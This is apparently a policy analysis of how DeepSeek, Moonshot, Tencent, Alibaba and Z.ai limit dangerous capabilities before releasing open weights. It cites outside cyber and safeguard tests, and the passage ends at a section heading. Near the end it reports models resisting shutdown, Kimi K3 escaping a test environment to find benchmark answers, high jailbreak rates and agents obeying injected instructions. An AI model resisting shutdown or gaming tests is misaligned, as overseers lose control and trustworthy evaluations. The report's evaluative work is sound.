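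At L2 and L3, DeepSeek carries out a red-line analysis, which estimates how much risk would remain after safeguards and how close that risk would come to a red line. If the remaining risk is unacceptable, DeepSeek can pause the release, switch to another version of the model or remove the dangerous capability. Removing the capability is the most useful option for open weights, because it changes the file that people download.

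At L2, DeepSeek considers a staged release. For example, it could run the model as a hosted service for two months and publish the weights only if no serious problem appears. This would give it time to fix faults before the weights are released.

A newly established AI ethics committee must approve the release of weights for any model at L2 or L3. The committee has at least seven members, including a chair and two vice chairs. They come from management and from the security, legal, policy, model, product and operations teams, and outside experts may join when necessary. The people who built a model and the people who will sell it therefore help decide whether it is safe to publish. This is not unusual inside a company, and the committee needs their knowledge. But the committee's independence depends on how it votes and whether management can overrule it, and Yicai Global's description specifies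 neither.

The committee's approval is specific to the weights. Exame pointed out that permission to offer a model through the website or API does not automatically allow DeepSeek to publish its weights. A model with strong cyber skills might be acceptable on DeepSeek's own servers but too dangerous to release for download. DeepSeek used to publish nearly everything, so customers could expect it to release the weights of models it offered online. They now have less reason to expect this, which matters to companies that want to run a model on their own machines.

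DeepSeek has also promised to publish a model card, a document describing a model's abilities and limits, with every general-purpose release, and to add a technical report where appropriate, according to 智东西's *刚刚，DeepSeek改写规则！不是所有模型都能开源* (2026). The model card is the obvious place to state a model's four levels and the outcome of the assessment. Stating only that the model passed would be much less useful, because readers could not tell whether it had passed by a wide margin or DeepSeek had argued that a narrow one was enough.

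### The same model at two levels

An invented example shows how the levels work. Suppose DeepSeek finishes a new model, Model A, and gives it a test in each area with a maximum score of 100. A higher score means a more dangerous capability. All the numbers are made up:

| Area | Model A | Strongest open-weight model | Frontier models | Level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cyberattacks | 70 | 65 | 90 | L2 |
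| Chemical and biological risks | 40 | 55 | 75 | L1 |
| Harmful manipulation | 50 | 60 | 80 | L1 |
| Loss of control | 30 | 45 | 70 | L1 |

Model A is L2 in cyber because it beats the best open-weight model but falls well short of the frontier. One L2 result is presumably enough to send the model to the ethics committee, since publishing the weights would release its capabilities in all four areas. DeepSeek would analyse the cyber risk against its red lines, try to reduce it and ask the committee for approval.

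Now suppose a rival publishes the weights of a model that scores 75 in cyber while the committee is still deliberating. Model A still scores 70 and can carry out the same attacks, but it now scores below the strongest open-weight model, so it is L1 in all four areas. DeepSeek no longer needs the committee's approval and can publish Model A's weights after the ordinary safety assessment.

The boundary between L2 and L3 moves in the same way. If the frontier models had scored only 68 in cyber when DeepSeek finished Model A, Model A would have been L3, and DeepSeek would have had to find a safety margin before publishing it. Once American companies released models that scored 90, Model A would have dropped to L2. DeepSeek's obligations can therefore lighten when other companies build more dangerous models, even if those companies never publish their weights.

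### Does a release add anything to the danger?

The argument for moving levels rests on marginal risk, the risk a release adds beyond what other available models and tools already make possible. An attacker who can download a model that scores 75 gains little from another that scores 70. If DeepSeek kept Model A closed, the attacker would use the rival's model, while researchers and businesses would lose a useful tool. DeepSeek would also lose customers to its less careful rival.

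This is a good argument about a single release. An L1 model is, by definition, less capable than something people can already download, so releasing it doesn't raise the highest capability available to attackers in that area. If every developer followed DeepSeek's levels, only an L2 or L3 model could raise that maximum, and somebody would have analysed the risk before its release.

This reasoning becomes a problem when many developers use it, or when some don't assess the risk at all. OpenAI released gpt-oss after concluding that the model was not "substantially" more dangerous than existing models. Özcan and colleagues object that the baseline for such a comparison keeps changing. Within weeks, DeepSeek and Alibaba had published models of similar capability without presenting comparable evaluations. Each new model can then become part of the baseline for the next, even if nobody has shown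 that the baseline is safe.

Suppose, in the same invented example, that DeepSeek's experts believe an open model with a cyber score above 72 would cross a red line. DeepSeek then builds Model B, which scores 74. Both Model B and the rival's model, at 75, are above the red line, but Model B is L1 because a more capable model is already available. The additional red-line analysis starts at L2, so Model B's level would not trigger it.

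DeepSeek might still stop Model B. L1 models must pass a safety assessment, and the company has promised not to release a model if it judges the remaining risk unacceptable. But the levels don't provide a warning when one would be most useful. Someone inside the company would have to make the difficult case that a model is too dangerous even though users can already download something stronger.

The open-weight baseline is also very hard to lower, because a rival that regrets releasing a model cannot recall the copies. One careless developer can therefore permanently weaken DeepSeek's requirements. A developer's restraint can make them stricter. Moonshot removed cyber-related data from Kimi K3.1 Pro, which probably kept that model's cyber scores down. If Kimi is the strongest open-weight model in cyber, DeepSeek's boundary between L1 and L2 is now lower, and its rule therefore stricter, than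 if Moonshot had kept the data.

A capability score can also miss risks that a new model adds, even if the model is no more capable than an existing one. If a much smaller model, such as V4.1-Flash, had nearly the same hacking skills as Kimi K3.1 Pro, people who cannot afford the hardware to run Kimi could use those skills. The new model might also be easier for an attacker to retrain.

Delaying a release can have some value even when the capability is already public. Defenders may use the months after a rival's release to repair software and improve their monitoring, so that a second model with the same skills does less damage. DeepSeek's levels don't account for whether defenders have done this, because they measure only the models.

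Marginal risk is a reasonable basis for deciding which models deserve the most scrutiny, but a poor one for deciding that a risk is acceptable. DeepSeek could separate these decisions by doing a red-line analysis of every model above a fixed capability level, whatever other companies have published. Model B would then go to the committee, which might still approve it because the rival's model was already available, but would have to make that argument openly, at least inside the company.

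### Where the boundaries lie

The same model can receive a different level depending on which test DeepSeek chooses and which models it uses for comparison. On the cyber test ExploitBench, for example, a new DeepSeek model that scored 95 would beat Claude Opus 5.5 but not GPT-6 Astra. It would be L3 if matching Opus were enough, and L2 if it had to match Astra. 智东西 describes a comparison with a "frontier reference set", which could mean either.

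Measurement error could also change the result. In the invented example, Model A was five points above the strongest open-weight model, less than the gap between Moonshot's and Alibaba's scores for Opus 5.5 on the same test. A difference in the tools or time that testers gave the two models could have made Model A L1 from the start. DeepSeek would therefore need to test its own model and the reference models under the same conditions and put equal effort into bringing out what each can do.

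L2 could become quite narrow as well. Özcan and colleagues wrote that the strongest open-weight models trailed closed systems by about 15%. As that gap shrinks, fewer models will fall within it. A new model that clearly beat the best open-weight system would then often go straight to L3, and DeepSeek would have to find a safety margin before publishing the kind of model it most wants to release.

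### The Chinese framework behind the red lines

DeepSeek appears to have drawn on earlier Chinese work for its red lines. The policy refers to version 2.0 of the *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* by Concordia AI and Shanghai AI Lab, according to *DeepSeek的AI安全红线政策，符合国内的监管要求吗？* (数码风物志, 2026). The article is labelled as AI-generated, so it is weak evidence by itself, but the connection is plausible because DeepSeek had commissioned Concordia AI to test its V4-Pro model. Concordia published the results on 25 November, about a week before the policy came out.

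The framework's first version, from July 2025, is a guide that any developer could adopt. It has six stages: identifying risks, setting thresholds, analysing the risks, evaluating them against the thresholds, reducing them and governing the whole process. Its red lines cover cyberattacks, biological threats, large-scale persuasion and harmful manipulation, and loss of control, which are almost the same as DeepSeek's four areas.

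The framework has two kinds of threshold. A red line marks an outcome that a developer must not tolerate. A yellow line is an early warning that a model is getting close. Between them, the lines create three zones:

- Green: the developer can deploy the model in the normal way and keep monitoring it.
- Yellow: the developer needs stronger safeguards and should control who can use the model.
- Red: the developer should suspend deployment, development or both.

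To decide which zone a model is in, the developer considers where the model will run, where the threat comes from and which capability would make the harm possible. For example, if a model can help a trained biologist with a dangerous experiment, offering it to a few vetted laboratories creates a different level of risk from publishing its weights, although the capability is the same. DeepSeek applies this idea by assessing the hosted service and the open weights separately.

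DeepSeek kept the areas and the red lines, but its levels work differently from the yellow lines. A yellow line is based on what a model can do and how people could use it to cause harm, so it does not have to move when a rival releases a stronger model. DeepSeek decides when its own models need more attention by comparing them with other companies' models. This is easier to apply, since comparing two test scores takes less work than estimating the chance of a catastrophe, but the baseline moves as other companies release stronger models.

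The other main difference is that the 2025 framework may require a developer to stop building a model that enters the red zone, while the measures reported from DeepSeek's policy all concern the model's release. Under those measures, DeepSeek would withhold the model or change it, but would not have to stop training a more capable successor.

### Compared with OpenAI's framework

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, in its version of April 2025, is a useful comparison because it also sorts models by dangerous capability. It covers biological and chemical risks, cybersecurity, and AI systems that can speed up their own improvement. DeepSeek's policy is broader in one respect, since OpenAI stopped tracking persuasion as a separate category in that version. The two documents differ on most other points:

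| Question | DeepSeek (December 2026) | OpenAI (April 2025) |
|---|---|---|
| Thresholds | Comparison with other models, then expert judgement about red lines | Written descriptions of "High" and "Critical" capabilities |
| Security of weights | No specific standard reported | Security controls from "High" upwards |
| Internal use | Levels govern public release | Also covers some powerful agents that only OpenAI uses |
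| Outside review | Outside experts may join the committee when necessary | Outside tests and expert opinions when OpenAI considers them warranted |
| Stopping development | No stated condition reported | A halt at "Critical" until OpenAI has specified adequate safeguards |

OpenAI's thresholds are not numerical limits either. In cybersecurity, a model is "High" if, for instance, it can automate complete attacks on reasonably well-defended targets. Experts have to decide which targets meet that description, but the description does not change when another company releases a stronger model. For biological and chemical weapons, OpenAI compares the help a model gives a novice with the help available from 2021 tools. Because that baseline is fixed, a new model's risk does not seem smaller just because earlier AI models already offered similar help.

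OpenAI may relax its requirements if another company releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It must first confirm that the risks have changed, publicly acknowledge the adjustment, and conclude that it does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. DeepSeek's adjustment is part of the definition of its levels, so when a stronger open model appears, Model A becomes L1 and DeepSeek does not have to announce anything. This difference in procedure probably matters more than the difference in wording between the thresholds, because a public announcement gives critics a chance to object.

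DeepSeek seems to have paid too little attention to the security of unreleased weights. If the company decides that an L3 model is too dangerous to publish and thieves then copy the weights from its servers, the result could be worse than an open release, because the thieves would have the model but defenders and independent researchers would not.

The main risk from internal use is loss of control. A model that writes code and operates a company's systems could cause damage long before anyone outside has access to it. DeepSeek intends its policy to cover the whole life of a model, so its staff may well assess such risks before release. But the requirements attached to L1, L2 and L3 take effect when the company wants to release a model, so they would do little against an accident during training or internal use.

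On paper, OpenAI looks stricter about stopping development, but companies' actions can differ from their promises. OpenAI and Anthropic had both loosened their pledges to pause. Yet 刘 reported that OpenAI announced on 18 November 2026 that it had paused internal model training to meet its safety standards. 刘 also reported that Anthropic had postponed the first stage of training for its next model from November to January. DeepSeek could likewise be more or less careful than its policy requires.

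### Who decides that the margin is wide enough

According to Actualno's *И в Китай се разтревожиха за безопасността* (2026), DeepSeek acknowledges that its red lines rest mainly on expert judgement about frontier safety and on an international discussion that is still at an early stage. This makes the rule hard to check. Two experts could agree on every test result for an L3 model but disagree about whether the remaining risk is acceptable. Without a numerical limit or a detailed description, neither could show that the other had misapplied the policy.

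The safety margin has the same weakness. DeepSeek must make a traceable written record of it before publishing an L3 model's weights. Managers could later find out who approved the release and why, which gives the people involved some reason to be careful. But the record is internal and DeepSeek does not have to publish it, so outsiders would have to assume that the margin existed.

DeepSeek also controls nearly every part of the process. It runs the tests, chooses the reference models, fills the committee from its own teams and can rewrite the rules. It plans to review the policy at least once a year and to update it for significant regulatory changes or when new risks require it, according to Bnews' *DeepSeek công bố chính sách quản lý rủi ro AI*. No outside body is known to have the power to enforce the policy. 刘 doubted that companies would keep such promises when safety conflicts with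 commercial interests. DeepSeek's interest in publishing will be greatest at L3, because a downloadable model that matched the American leaders would bring it more attention than any other release.

There is still a good case for leaving DeepSeek some flexibility. Test scores are a crude measure of danger, and a fixed limit can become meaningless when developers train for the test or attackers find new methods. One model may score 80 because it solves many harmless exercises, while another scores 60 but can do the one thing a criminal group needs. Experts can notice this difference, which a numerical limit does not account for. DeepSeek could also abandon the policy if the limit proved far too strict, and would have an excuse to publish if it proved too loose.

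DeepSeek also has a legitimate reason to keep some details of a safety margin private, since they could help attackers. But neither flexibility nor secrecy requires DeepSeek to be the only judge. An outside evaluator could read the internal record under a confidentiality agreement and publish a short opinion on whether the evidence supports the release. DeepSeek has already commissioned Concordia AI to test one model, so this should be feasible. The company could also publish each model's levels on its model card, along with the reference models and the comparison date. That would give attackers almost no help and would show when a model had become L1 only because a competitor had moved the baseline.

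DeepSeek is not known to have withheld any model under the policy, which was new as of early December 2026. Exame noted that the company did not name any model it would keep closed. Its next flagship will be a better test. If that model is L1 in every area, DeepSeek can publish the weights much as it did before, and outsiders will learn little about how seriously it takes the rules. If DeepSeek offers a model as a hosted service but keeps the weights closed after a red-line analysis, that would be much stronger evidence that the policy affects its decisions.

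## How Moonshot, Tencent, Alibaba and Z.ai limit dangerous capabilities

DeepSeek's policy allows the company to remove a dangerous capability from a model before publishing its weights. Moonshot had tried this with Kimi K3.1 Pro almost six weeks before the policy came out. Other developers used different methods. Tencent limited the cyber skills of Hy4, Alibaba did not publish the weights of Qwen4-Max, and Z.ai warned organisations about weaknesses in their systems before it published GLM-5.3.

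Most of these measures target hacking. In October 2026, researchers at the security company CrowdStrike said that hackers had used DeepSeek's model to attack organisations in 14 countries (Ding and Anderson, Bloomberg, November 2026).

### Moonshot removes cyber data

A large model learns in stages. In pretraining, it learns to predict the next piece of text from an enormous collection of writing and code. Mid-training continues this with a smaller, more carefully chosen collection. In reinforcement learning, the model attempts tasks, and training strengthens whatever led to success. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes K3.1 Pro as a version of Kimi K3 with far more training after pretraining, including reinforcement learning across hundreds of fields.

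As Moonshot increased this training, the model became steadily better at finding and exploiting software flaws. According to *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026), the company traced the improvement to security material in its mid-training data and security tasks in reinforcement learning. Maier concludes that nobody deliberately trained the model to hack. That seems a little generous, since somebody must have chosen the security tasks, although they may have been meant for defence.

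Moonshot removed security material and tasks from the training of the version it planned to publish, but kept general coding tasks. It also trained a version without these cuts to measure the difference, a comparison that few developers publish.

The company used an internal test called xdev-bench-hard, which consists of recently disclosed flaws in the Linux kernel, Node.js and other widely used software. For each flaw, the model receives the source code, the compiled program and a short hint. It then has three attempts to write an exploit, a program that uses the flaw to run the attacker's own code on the target. The target's standard protections are on. The task resembles that of a criminal who reads a public security notice and tries to break in before victims install the update.

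The table combines Moonshot's results from IT之家 and from Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*:

| Model | Score | Tasks solved, if the test has 21 |
|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3.1 Pro without the cuts | 90.5% | 19 |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 85.7% | 18 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro as released | 81.0% | 17 |
| GLM-5.3 | 57.1% | 12 |
| Kimi K3 | 33.3% | 7 |

The cuts doubled the model's failure rate from 9.5% to 19.0%, but an attacker cares more about the success rate. The released model can still exploit about eight in ten such flaws, compared with about nine in ten for the version without the cuts.

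The last column is calculated, not published. All five percentages fit a test with 21 tasks, the smallest number that would produce them. If the test has 21 tasks, the cuts raised the number of failures from two to four. That difference could easily be luck, because a model won't solve exactly the same tasks on every run. The evidence would be somewhat stronger if the test had 42 or 63 tasks, which would also fit the percentages.

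Nobody outside Moonshot had verified these figures when the company announced the model, according to a Reuters story published by AsiaOne. Outsiders can now examine the released model because its weights are on Hugging Face, as TechNode confirmed. But to measure the effect of the cuts, they would also need the version without them, which Moonshot has good reason not to publish. The company could let an outside tester run both versions on Moonshot's servers.

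### Why so much of the skill remained

The score rose by almost 48 points from K3 to K3.1 Pro. It would have risen by 57 without the cuts, so Moonshot prevented only about a sixth of the increase.

Most of the skill at writing exploits probably comes from being good at programming. To write one, a model has to understand unfamiliar code, work out what the computer is doing at each step, and keep correcting its failed attempts. Developers want coding models to do all of this. K3.1 Pro is much better than K3 at ordinary work of this kind. It scored 65.7% on Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test of command-line work, compared with 13% for K3, according to kv.by's *Moonshot AI выпустила ИИ-модель Kimi K3.1 Pro*.

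Scores on ExploitBench, a public benchmark, also indicate that K3.1 Pro has not lost the ability to hack. ExploitBench uses 41 flaws in the part of the Chrome browser that runs JavaScript and measures how far a model gets towards taking over the system. K3 scored 32.2% when UK AISI and CAISI tested it, as reported in The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*. Moonshot reports 74.7% for K3.1 Pro. The testers and their methods differed, so the exact increase is uncertain.

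K3.1 Pro may also have kept some security knowledge from K3. According to Maier, the cuts applied to mid-training and reinforcement learning, so they could not remove what K3 had already learned during pretraining. A model that Moonshot filtered from the beginning would test the method better.

### Behind the frontier, by Moonshot's own measure

Moonshot said of K3.1 Pro that it aimed not to publish weights that would "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability", which still allows the model to be good at hacking. This is an argument from marginal risk, much like the one behind DeepSeek's levels.

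K3.1 Pro scored slightly below DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, whose weights were already public, on xdev-bench-hard, but would have scored above it without the cuts. If DeepSeek's later policy had applied to K3.1 Pro, and this had been the only cyber test, the cuts would have moved the model down to L1, the level with the lightest requirements. But the gap between the two models is less than five points, or a single task if the test has 21, which is too small to show which model is more dangerous.

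Moonshot also said that K3.1 Pro remained behind proprietary models that had been public for at least three months. Maier objects that outsiders cannot check this comparison because it rests on an internal benchmark. The results that IT之家 reprinted include no xdev-bench-hard score for any American model, but they show Claude Fable 5.1, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra ahead on ExploitBench, with scores from 83 to 100, so the general claim is plausible. However, a downloaded copy of Kimi lacks the service-side protections of hosted American models, so its lower capability is less reassuring than it sounds.

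The standard also allows open models to become steadily more dangerous, because each time the proprietary models improve, Moonshot can publish a more capable open model that is still behind them. The company accepts this and argues that capability should spread gradually so that defenders also have time to use it. This could work if defenders repair their systems faster than open models improve. But the improvement from K3 to K3.1 Pro was not very gradual, as the score on xdev-bench-hard more than doubled within a few months.

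### What the cuts leave out

Moonshot's cuts concern only cyberattacks. On BioMysteryBench, a biology benchmark in the same set of results, K3.1 Pro scored 80.6%, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash 80.0% and GLM-5.3 79.6%, while the American models scored between 78.9% and 81.9%. The benchmark does not measure whether a model can help someone make a weapon, and a good score is mostly good for medicine. But the Chinese models match the American ones on this benchmark and are clearly behind in cybersecurity, so the argument that an open model is safe because closed ones are far ahead would be much weaker in biology.

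Removing cyber data also does little to prevent loss of control. Constantin reported that K3 drew criticism in August after it broke out of a test environment and looked for a benchmark's answers online. A model can do this with ordinary programming skills if it tends to ignore its limits. To prevent it, Moonshot would have to change the model's behaviour and secure the test environment.

### The cost to useful work

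Moonshot's cuts did not obviously reduce the model's general usefulness. K3.1 Pro scored 55 points on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, which combines several benchmarks. That was 11 points more than K3 and the highest score of any open-weight model, kv.by reported. The gap between the best open and closed models shrank from 12 points to three.

This doesn't prove that the cuts didn't lower K3.1 Pro's score, because the model also received much more training than K3 and might have scored 56 or 57 without them. To measure the effect, Moonshot would have to publish results on ordinary coding tasks for the versions with and without the cuts, as it did for exploits.

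Any harm from Moonshot's cuts to K3.1 Pro's skill probably falls mainly on defenders, who often write exploits for legitimate reasons. For example, a hospital might have 200 known flaws in its old software and be able to repair only ten a week. If a model can show which flaws an intruder could use, the hospital can repair those first. Moonshot argues that open weights help organisations secure neglected systems like this, but its cuts make K3.1 Pro slightly worse at the job. Because the model kept most of its skill, the cuts do little harm to defenders and also provide little protection.

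### Whether the gap lasts after release

Filtering dangerous material out of training data should give more lasting protection than teaching a model to refuse, because restoring missing knowledge is harder than removing refusals. Refusals had also done little to limit Moonshot's K3, which attempted offensive cyber work in the government tests despite its safeguards, according to the US standards agency NIST.

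Filtering training data should work best when the dangerous knowledge is specialised, hard to find and of little use for anything else, as is some knowledge about biological weapons. An amateur would struggle to collect it and might not recognise which parts were correct. Cybersecurity is a much harder case, because security researchers publish much of their work and much of the skill is ordinary programming. A model can also read information during use that it did not learn in training. K3.1 Pro can take in about a million tokens at once, the equivalent of several long books, so missing facts are less of an obstacle than they would be for a model that can take in less text.

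Developers also have to decide how strictly to filter. Usually a program scores each document, and the developer discards those above a cut-off. A strict cut-off also removes harmless material, such as a textbook chapter on how computers manage memory, while a loose one keeps documents that teach dangerous skills in other words. Moonshot still faces this trade-off. It kept general coding tasks, accepting a high exploit score to avoid losing much useful ability.

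Further training by third parties is a normal use of open weights. Moonshot's licence allows users to modify, fine-tune and redistribute K3.1 Pro, according to Metro Libre. A security company could legitimately train the model on its own collection of flaws to make it better at defence, then publish the result. This would shrink the cyber gap without anyone intending harm. For now, the cost of retraining a 2.8-trillion-parameter model is a real obstacle for small groups, but much less of one for a state or a large company.

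For K3.1 Pro, whether the capability cuts withstand retraining matters less than how capable the model already is. It solved 81% of the exploit tasks without any retraining, and completely reversing the cuts would add less than ten percentage points.

Li Xiaojian of Fangcun AI told Ding and Anderson that removing offensive material was "a good balance between cost and effectiveness", though not perfect. He is right about the cost, but Moonshot's figures make the effectiveness harder to defend, unless the company filters more strictly or starts filtering earlier in training.

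### Tencent's defensive training for Hy4

Ding and Anderson reported that Tencent reduced Hy4's cyber functions before releasing the model in November 2026. Tencent said it had restricted the model's cyber training to defensive uses and had run internal tests on cyber and biology. At an event in Hong Kong that month, Tencent's chief AI scientist, Yao Shunyu, who used to work at OpenAI, said that models' cyber abilities, and soon their biological ones, would "reach a threshold where it's actually possible to do harm".

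This method is less drastic than Moonshot's because Tencent can keep security material that helps defenders. A model might learn to recognise an intrusion in a computer's logs, explain why a piece of code is unsafe and fix it. Tencent would leave out exercises in breaking into systems. Companies would get a more useful security assistant than a model trained without any security material.

Attack and defence both begin with finding a flaw, so training a model to find and repair flaws also teaches it the first step of an attack. An attacker must then turn the flaw into a working exploit, and Moonshot's results suggest that general coding skill gives a model most of the ability this requires. Hy4 could therefore be better at attacks than a model without security training, even if Tencent never trained it to carry them out.

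Tests could show whether that happened. The most useful one would compare Hy4's score on an exploit benchmark with that of a version given ordinary security training. Tencent should also test the model after someone has tried to train the missing skill into it, because defensive knowledge is a good foundation for offensive work. That probably makes Tencent's restriction easier to reverse than the complete removal of cyber data, although confirming this would require a direct comparison.

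Tencent's internal biology test is useful, but it protects people only if the company changes or withholds Hy4 when the result is bad. It is unclear whether Tencent has released the weights and system cards it promised for Hy4. If it publishes the weights well before the safety results, users will be able to download the model before anyone outside the company can judge whether the limits work.

### Alibaba withholds the weights of Qwen4-Max

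Keeping the weights of Qwen4-Max private, as Alibaba does, gives the strongest protection against retraining because outsiders cannot change weights they do not have. It also lets Alibaba respond to any dangerous ability it discovers later, not just those related to cyberattacks. This protection would end if someone stole the weights or Alibaba published them.

The safety benefit of hosting a model depends on how Alibaba uses its control over it. Without good filters, a hosted model can help an attacker as much as a downloaded one, at least until someone notices. Besides using filters, Alibaba removed training data that would have strengthened Qwen4-Max's attack capabilities.

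Alibaba's decision to withhold Qwen4-Max's weights restricts users more than Moonshot's or Tencent's measures do. A bank that is not allowed to send customer data to an outside company cannot run the model in its own data centre instead. Researchers cannot study its internals, and businesses cannot adapt the full version to their own work. These users can wait for the smaller open Qwen4 models or choose a competitor such as Kimi. If many choose Kimi, Alibaba's decision will have reduced the risk from Qwen4-Max but not the number of powerful models in circulation.

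Alibaba also has a commercial reason to keep the weights private. It sells computing and model access through its cloud business, and if the weights were public, another cloud company could sell the same model for less without paying to train it. Open weights have brought Alibaba many users, and Ding and Anderson note that Qwen is among the most downloaded open-weight families in the world. But a company with that many users may decide it no longer needs to give away its best model to attract more.

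Alibaba's plan to publish smaller Qwen4 models is consistent with either motive, safety or revenue, because smaller models are usually less dangerous but are also less valuable to sell. The fact that Alibaba removed attack data is better evidence that it cares about safety, since a company that only wanted to protect its revenue could have kept the weights closed without weakening the model. But this is stronger evidence that Alibaba worries about cyber misuse than that it withheld the weights for that reason.

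ByteDance has long kept most of its models closed, which gives it the same control over misuse as Alibaba, but few people would call that a safety policy. Alibaba's decision to withhold Qwen4-Max would look more like one if the company said which test results or safeguards would allow it to publish the model. DeepSeek has now stated such conditions in general terms. MiniMax cannot control misuse this way for models whose weights it has published, and would have to make such models safer before release.

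### Z.ai warns organisations before opening GLM-5.3

In August 2026, Z.ai took a different approach, trying to make potential targets safer before attackers could get GLM-5.3. Ding and Anderson reported that before Z.ai published the model's weights, it carried out security reviews and alerted organisations to vulnerabilities in their systems.

Similarly, security researchers have long reported flaws privately to the software's maker and given it time to prepare a fix before publishing the details. Before releasing a model's weights, a developer can use the model to search important software for flaws, report any it finds to the software's owners, and give them time to respond.

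Suppose a developer's model finds 100 serious flaws in widely used programs. The developer reports them all to the programs' makers and waits three months before releasing the weights. In that time the makers fix 80, and three quarters of users install the fixes. An attacker who then uses the model to find the same 100 flaws can exploit 20 of them against everyone and the other 80 against the quarter of users who did not update. The warnings make most users much safer, but hardly anyone is completely safe.

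The attacker can also search software that Z.ai never examined, such as a target company's private software. He may use more computing power than Z.ai did, or a better method invented a year later. The warnings protect best against attacks on popular software in the first months after release, when many people are trying out the new model.

Unlike the other measures, this one leaves the model's useful abilities intact, so defenders get the full version, and it still works however someone retrains the model, because repaired flaws stay repaired. However, it does not limit what GLM-5.3 itself can do. If someone trains the model to be better at hacking, the earlier warnings will not help against the new flaws it finds.

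How well this worked depends on details that are not public, above all how many organisations Z.ai warned and how much time it gave them. A week would be enough to change a setting on a website, but not for a manufacturer to repair equipment in thousands of factories. Z.ai could publish these numbers after the repairs without naming the organisations or describing the flaws.

Warnings were also more reasonable for GLM-5.3 than they would have been for a stronger model. In Moonshot's tests, GLM-5.3 solved 57.1% of the tasks on xdev-bench-hard and was well behind K3.1 Pro on ExploitBench. As models improve, they will find more flaws than their developers can report and software makers can fix in a few months. Z.ai has been more cautious with GLM-5.4 and is holding back its weights while it works on the model itself.

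## What outside tests of Chinese models have found

Moonshot's figures on the hacking skill of Kimi K3.1 Pro come from its own test. Third-party evaluations, which other organisations design and run, are a check on such claims. In these evaluations, Chinese models have been several months behind the leading American ones in cyber skills, and their safeguards have often failed against attempts to bypass them. In late 2026, two Beijing organisations also found that DeepSeek's models sometimes interfere with attempts to shut them down.

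A high score is worrying in a capability test but reassuring in a safeguard test. Capability tests measure how much a model could do for an attacker, and testers often switch off its safeguards first. Safeguard tests measure how often the model refuses harmful requests or keeps to its instructions. A strong model can be dangerous even if it passes most safeguard tests, and a weak one can fail them all without being very dangerous.

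### From R1 to V4-Pro

In January 2025, shortly after DeepSeek released its reasoning model R1, researchers at Cisco and the University of Pennsylvania attacked it with 50 prompts drawn at random from HarmBench, a public collection of harmful requests. R1 answered all 50. The sample was small, but R1 would very probably have answered more than 90% of the full collection. Cisco sells AI security products, so it had a commercial interest in a striking result, but it also ran the same test on American models. Meta's open-weight Llama 3.1 405B answered 96% of the prompts, and OpenAI's o1-preview answered 26%.

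CAISI found a wider gap in September 2025, when it evaluated R1, its update R1-0528, and V3.1. When testers used a common jailbreaking method, R1-0528 complied with 94% of openly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models in the test. Agents built on R1-0528 were also, on average, 12 times as likely as those built on the American models to follow malicious instructions that an outsider had inserted into their tasks.

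These early models were not very good at cyberattacks. In November 2025, CAISI tested Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking on CVE-Bench, a test of exploiting known software flaws. It scored 50.5%, compared with 26.7% for R1 and 36.7% for V3.1, so the best Chinese score had almost doubled in ten months. OpenAI's GPT-5 and Anthropic's Opus 4 both scored about 66%. CAISI also published figures on K2 Thinking's political censorship, which was much heavier in Chinese than in English, but none on its resistance to attack.

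DeepSeek's safeguards had not improved nearly as much by April 2026, when it released V4-Pro. In *Security Stress Test*, written for the American research group FAR.AI, Struppek, McIntyre and Pelrine (2026) found that the model refused every harmful request that testers put to it directly, but that its safeguards failed in 98% to 100% of adversarial tests. V4-Pro thus resisted attacks hardly better than R1 had fifteen months earlier. The weakness is more serious in V4-Pro because a successful attacker gets help from a much stronger model.

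### How far the models trail in cyber skills

CAISI (2026) tested V4-Pro on nine benchmarks in five fields and put it about eight months behind the best American models. In cybersecurity, V4-Pro solved an estimated 32% of a set of 285 difficult challenges, against 46% for Anthropic's Opus 4.6 and 71% for OpenAI's GPT-5.5. CAISI's combined score across all the benchmarks was 800 for V4-Pro and 1,260 for GPT-5.5, each plus or minus 28. That gap means GPT-5.5 would have about a 93% chance of solving a task that V4-Pro had an even chance of solving.

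UK AISI measured a smaller gap in a test of cyber skills alone. Its *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published in the summer of 2026, reported results for V4-Pro and Z.ai's GLM-5.2. The institute gave each model five attempts at each of 70 short tasks, which ranged from novice to expert level. GLM-5.2 did about as well as the best closed models released four months before it, and V4-Pro did about as well as one released five months before it. In 2025, the institute had measured gaps of six to ten months for open-weight models.

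The institute also ran each model ten times on a simulated attack on a company network that would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 was nearly seven months behind, and V4-Pro did worse than a seven-month-old Anthropic model that was not at the frontier when it was released. The Chinese models seem to have more trouble sustaining a long attack than solving a single problem. The institute considers these results weaker evidence than those from the short tasks because it used only a few such networks.

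Low prices partly make up for this. A full run on the network cost about $85 with Opus 4.5 or 4.6 but an estimated $1.19 with V4-Pro, so an attacker could make about 70 attempts with V4-Pro for the price of one with Opus. Extra attempts help most where failures have no consequences, as in the simulation, whereas one clumsy attempt on a real network could alert the defenders.

In July 2026 the two governments tested Kimi K3 together. These are the main results from UK AISI and CAISI's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), with the American average on ExploitBench from Shen (2026), in *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows*:

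| Measure | Kimi K3 | Most capable US models |
|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench score | 32.2% | 76.2% on average |
| Flaws that the model exploited fully | 0 of 41 | 20 of 41 on average |
| Steps completed in the 32-step network attack | 17 on average | 28.5 on average |

K3 completed the whole network attack in one of its ten attempts. The two best closed models had done so in six and seven of theirs, while GLM-5.2, the strongest open-weight model a month earlier, had reached only step 11 on average. The test shows that K3 can complete the attack, but ten attempts are too few to establish how often, since one success is compatible with a true rate anywhere from below 1% to about 45%. The testers concluded that K3 could attack small, weakly defended companies by itself if someone first gave it access to the network.

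The comparison understates how useful K3 was to criminals. The testers switched off the American models' system-level safeguards, which are on in the public versions, to measure the models' full skill. K3 attempted the attacks with its own safeguards in place. An ordinary attacker might therefore have got more help from K3 than from a stronger American model that blocked the requests.

The results also went out of date quickly. By late October, Moonshot had reported an ExploitBench score for K3.1 Pro that was close to the July average for American models.

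### Whether the government tests are fair

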